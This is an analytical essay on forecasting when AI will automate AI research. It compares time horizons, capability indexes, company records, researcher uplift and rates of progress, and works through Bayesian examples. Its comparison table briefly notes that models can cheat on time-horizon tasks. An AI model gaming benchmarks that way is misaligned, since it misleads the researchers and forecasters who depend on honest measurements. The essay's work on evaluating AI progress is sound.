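| Anthropic's records of how much R&D AI does | Late 2027 |
| The growing gain in research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain the cycle | Some time in 2027 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
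| Runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The seven forecasts are not independent, because most of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's records or what Anthropic's staff reported. A mistake about Anthropic would therefore shift several of the dates together. The group says METR's report influenced its forecasts more than any other source.

Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as more certain than it is, because it leaves out the possibility that the model was right and the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to one of 1.2. If a measurement of 1.7 is ten times more likely when the true speed-up is 1.7, it raises the probability of that speed-up to only 29%. Someone who distrusts the original 4% could reasonably end up much higher.

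Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation records has a different weakness, which is that the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share had been 13% six months earlier. If it keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 100% in a year. If it rises by 13 percentage points every six months, it gets there in 34 months. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 95% after 28 months and 99% after 40. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the last few percent may be the hardest to automate.

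The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the records are little evidence about an intelligence explosion, whatever curve they follow. He says delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from automating a whole process, and automating a process is another step away from faster progress. The highest automation level on Anthropic's chart, level 5, was still at 0%. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and notes that software engineering didn't become obsolete when AI started to write nearly all the code at some companies. This is good evidence against treating the level just below 5 as full automation. It is weaker evidence about AI that can also choose its own experiments, since the coding agents in his example mostly can't.

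Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the large uplift figures by asking what companies would give up to keep their AI. The informal figure of 12 came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions. If the uplift were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models. The 98% figure assumes that making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many.

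OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and according to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. The uplift compared with no AI would be higher, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Even so, asking about trade-offs probably gives a more realistic estimate than asking people how many times more productive they feel.

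Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's report covers AI research at one company and does not address whether AI would quickly learn other fields, where data may be slow to collect. The forecast for TED-AI is therefore much less well supported than the forecast for SAR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, although he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it arrived by the end of 2028. His estimate is easier to defend than calling SAR in 2027 likely, which relies heavily on one uncertain measurement.

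### Panels with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

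Those dates don't directly contradict a forecast of SAR in 2027. An AI system could transform AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist, and a single occupation where AI still lagged would delay the panel's event. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, months before METR's report.

In a pilot study described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, forecasters raised their estimated chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress, but only to 18%, on the assumption that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. They evidently thought AI could do well on such projects without greatly speeding up the field. A forecaster who treats long time horizons as nearly sufficient for a sharp acceleration needs an argument for why that panel was wrong.

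The recent record gives some reason to move the dates that forecasting panels give earlier. In October, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

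Applying the same stretch to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by about January 2027 would put the date between then and late 2030. That is a large extrapolation from forecasts about much shorter periods. Todd's record also covers only how fast AI improved, and a panel can underestimate progress on benchmarks yet be right that some occupations will take decades to automate.

### What the misses teach

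On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. By March 5, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

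Cotra changed her mind mostly because of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's collection then had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She also cited agents that had done very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

In November METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week (40 hours). Her January median of 24 hours was therefore too low, but the result was at the edge of her range. Her March guess may turn out too high, though METR's new tasks include harder kinds of work than she had in mind. The January error looks smaller in doublings. From Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, 24 hours is 2.3 doublings and 40 hours is three, a difference of less than three months at METR's latest rate. Forecasters should score horizon predictions in doublings, because the same error in doublings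 amounts to more hours at longer horizons.

Greenblatt overreacted in the other direction in August 2025, after GPT-5 fell well short of the fastest forecasts. He became more doubtful about very short timelines and calculated that if horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would take four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. METR's later estimate of 131 days per doubling would cut that to about three years. A single model above or below the trend is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

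Greenblatt also expected AI to be making overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 times implied by METR's central estimates. His range fits the uplift figures that he and others had found most credible. Todd calculated in the spring that an uplift of 1.6 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. So either uplift grew very quickly after the spring, or METR's estimates are too high, or the usual conversion from uplift to progress is wrong. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which, so researcher uplift is the metric most in need of better data.

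The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it, later raised this to about 75%. The scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening within 2027. Those dates don't account for slower growth in compute and staff. But in the AI Futures Project's November estimate, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

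A single percentage for how well a scenario is doing therefore leaves out a lot. It also depends on the averaging method. Even in February, averaging over categories of predictions gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, because some categories contained many more predictions than others. Someone using the scenario to forecast a self-improvement cycle should give most weight to its predictions about research, and little to those about how much the public talks about AI.

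Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have also moved their timelines earlier twice in a row. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved to November 2027. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. A forecaster who expects the next revision to go the same way should make it now. When the group introduced its current model in December 2025, however, its forecast for full coding automation was about three years later than that of its previous model.

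### The metrics side by side

The table compares the six families of metrics. Lead time is how early a family could give warning of full automation, and headroom is how much further it can go before it stops distinguishing between models or companies.

| Family | What it measures | Relevance to research | Lead time | Headroom | Noise | Ease of gaming | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
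| Time horizons | Length of task AI can complete | Moderate, mostly for well-specified technical work | Long | Little beyond a working week | Low for the trend, high for one model | Moderate, since models can cheat and developers can train for such tasks | Good |
| Capability indexes | General ability across many tests | Low to moderate | Long | Lasts only as long as people add harder tests | About 3 ECI points either way for a new model | Moderate | Good for the ECI, poor for companies' versions |
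| Tests of research work | Quality of AI's work on pieces of AI R&D | High if they include judgement | Medium to long | Little on tasks a program scores, more on judgement tasks | High, because there are few tasks | Harder when experts grade the work | Partial |
| Company records | How much work people give AI | Low for code, high for research decisions | Short to medium | Little for shares near 100% | Low, but definitions differ | Easy for counts of activity | Only what companies release |
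| Researcher uplift | How much more researchers achieve with AI | High | Medium | No fixed limit | Very high in surveys | Easy in surveys, hard in trials | Little |
| Rates of progress | How much faster AI is improving | Direct, if AI is the cause | Short | Depends on the index used | High, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 at Anthropic | Moderate | The trend is partly public, the evidence on causes mostly isn't |

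The metrics that outsiders can check most easily tend to be the least relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development. Forecasters outside the AI companies should therefore forecast a wide range of dates, even when the public charts show a smooth trend.

Todd also watches two financial indicators that fall outside these families. One is revenue, which he likes because customers only pay more if AI is doing something useful. Combined revenue at leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in the total could speed up simply because Anthropic had become a larger share of it. Revenue also reflects how useful AI is to all customers, most of whom don't do AI research.

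The price of renting AI chips is a less familiar signal. If AI workers became nearly as valuable as human ones, companies would pay much more for the chips that run them. The price usually falls by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote in the spring. A chip shortage would also raise prices, so the signal is useful mainly alongside evidence about what companies are running on the chips.

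### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to combine indicators. They start with the odds that an event is near and multiply them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the event is near than if it isn't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that full automation is less than two years away. The odds are 1 to 4. She then sees two indicators, a longer time horizon and a higher index score, each of which is three times as likely if full automation is near. If the indicators are independent, she multiplies by three twice:

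1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 are a probability of 69%. But if the horizon and the index come from the same benchmarks, the index repeats what she has already learned. She should multiply by three only once:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 43%. The evidence looks the same in both cases, and whether she should consider full automation likely depends only on the overlap.

Suppose full automation is near in 20 of 100 situations like hers. The horizon rises in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 80, which gives 12 true alarms and 16 false ones. An independent index would rise in 60% of the 12 and 20% of the 16, so it would remove most of the false alarms. An index built on the same benchmarks as the horizon would rise in all 28 cases and remove no false alarms.

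Real indicators usually overlap partly, so the forecaster has to ask how much the second result should shift the odds once she knows the first. If it multiplies them by 1.5 instead of three, they become 9 to 8, a probability of 53%. Todd notes that METR's results correlate well with Anthropic's version of the ECI, so a high score on one should add little evidence for a model that has already done well on the other. A test of research judgement from a different organisation would add more, as would records showing that human hours per adopted improvement are falling.

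The same caution applies when two forecasts agree. If both use Anthropic's staff surveys, the second adds little new evidence.

Forecasters should also update on disappointing results. In the example, the horizon fails to rise in 40% of the situations where full automation is near and in 80% of those where it is not. A flat horizon should therefore halve the odds, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, or 11%. Tadepalli suspects that people revise their dates after alarming news but not after reassuring news. He points to Google DeepMind, whose newest public models have caught up with its rivals'. Yet its records of automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI help now determined which company led, the company with the most help should have pulled ahead. Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so this is modest evidence, but a forecaster who raised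 her odds after METR's report should lower them a little.

### When horizons rise but judgement stalls

Suppose time horizons keep doubling every four months over the next year, while AI makes no progress at designing experiments or choosing research directions. Averaging the two signals would suggest moderately fast progress toward full automation and would hide the difference between them, which is the most useful information.

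Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. AI could have a horizon of years on these tasks and still need a person to decide what is worth building.

It helps to compare more than two possibilities. The starting probabilities and likelihoods below are invented, and the calculation assumes the two signals are independent within each row.

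| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance that horizons stay on schedule | Chance that judgement stalls | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation is near | 20% | 90% | 20% | 9% |
| AI speeds up research, but people remain essential | 50% | 90% | 70% | 76% |
| AI has little effect on the pace of research | 30% | 30% | 70% | 15% |

Together, the signals more than halve the probability that full automation is near and greatly raise the probability that AI is speeding up research. The forecaster should now expect noticeable acceleration sooner, and full automation later, than she did before.

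She should first confirm that the stall is real, ideally by seeing whether a second organisation also finds it using different tasks, because a flat score on a few judgement tasks could be chance. She should also decide in advance how long a stall has to last before she changes her forecast, or she will be tempted to keep waiting for the result she expects.

Time horizons could stall while judgement improves. AI that chose experiments well but could not carry out long projects might still speed up research considerably, because people and short-running agents could do the experiments. Progress would then depend more on how well the company divided its projects into pieces.

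### Shifting the weights as people do less

How much weight each metric deserves depends on how much AI contributes to research. Before it contributes much, time horizons and capability indexes deserve most of the weight, because company records contain little relevant evidence. As AI takes on real work, the weight should shift toward researcher uplift, the decisions people delegate to AI and the measured rate of progress. A rising capability index then adds little information, since it is already clear that the models can do much of the technical work.

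Near full automation, the work that people still do largely determines the overall speed-up. If AI instantly does 90% of a fixed mix of work, the whole gets done ten times as fast, and at 99% it gets done a hundred times as fast. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, just as going from 50% to 75% does, but it barely shows on a chart of AI's share. Forecasters should therefore track the remaining human share, and how quickly it halves, instead of AI's share. They also need to know whether the remaining work is ordinary coding that AI will soon learn or decisions that no model has yet made well.

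Measurement error matters more as AI does more of the work. An estimate that AI does 95% of the work, give or take three percentage points, is compatible with a speed-up of anywhere from 12.5 to 50 times. Limited compute may prevent a company from reaching even the lower figure, so experiment compute needs more weight as human labour becomes less of a constraint.

Time horizons also matter less at this stage because people routinely split long projects into shorter tasks. Cotra therefore thinks teams of agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size, although she doubts this would fully work. A METR colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team of people would need. A project that takes one person a year but a large team three months would then count as three months, which may better reflect the part that can't be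 divided.

If AI already does almost everything in AI development except choose experiments, a judgement test deserves more weight than its small number of tasks would normally justify, because a real improvement in that skill could remove the last large delay within one generation of models. A false reading would also do more harm, so if judgement scores jump, the company should check at once whether its researchers are delegating more of their decisions and whether the experiments AI chooses are producing more improvements for the same compute.
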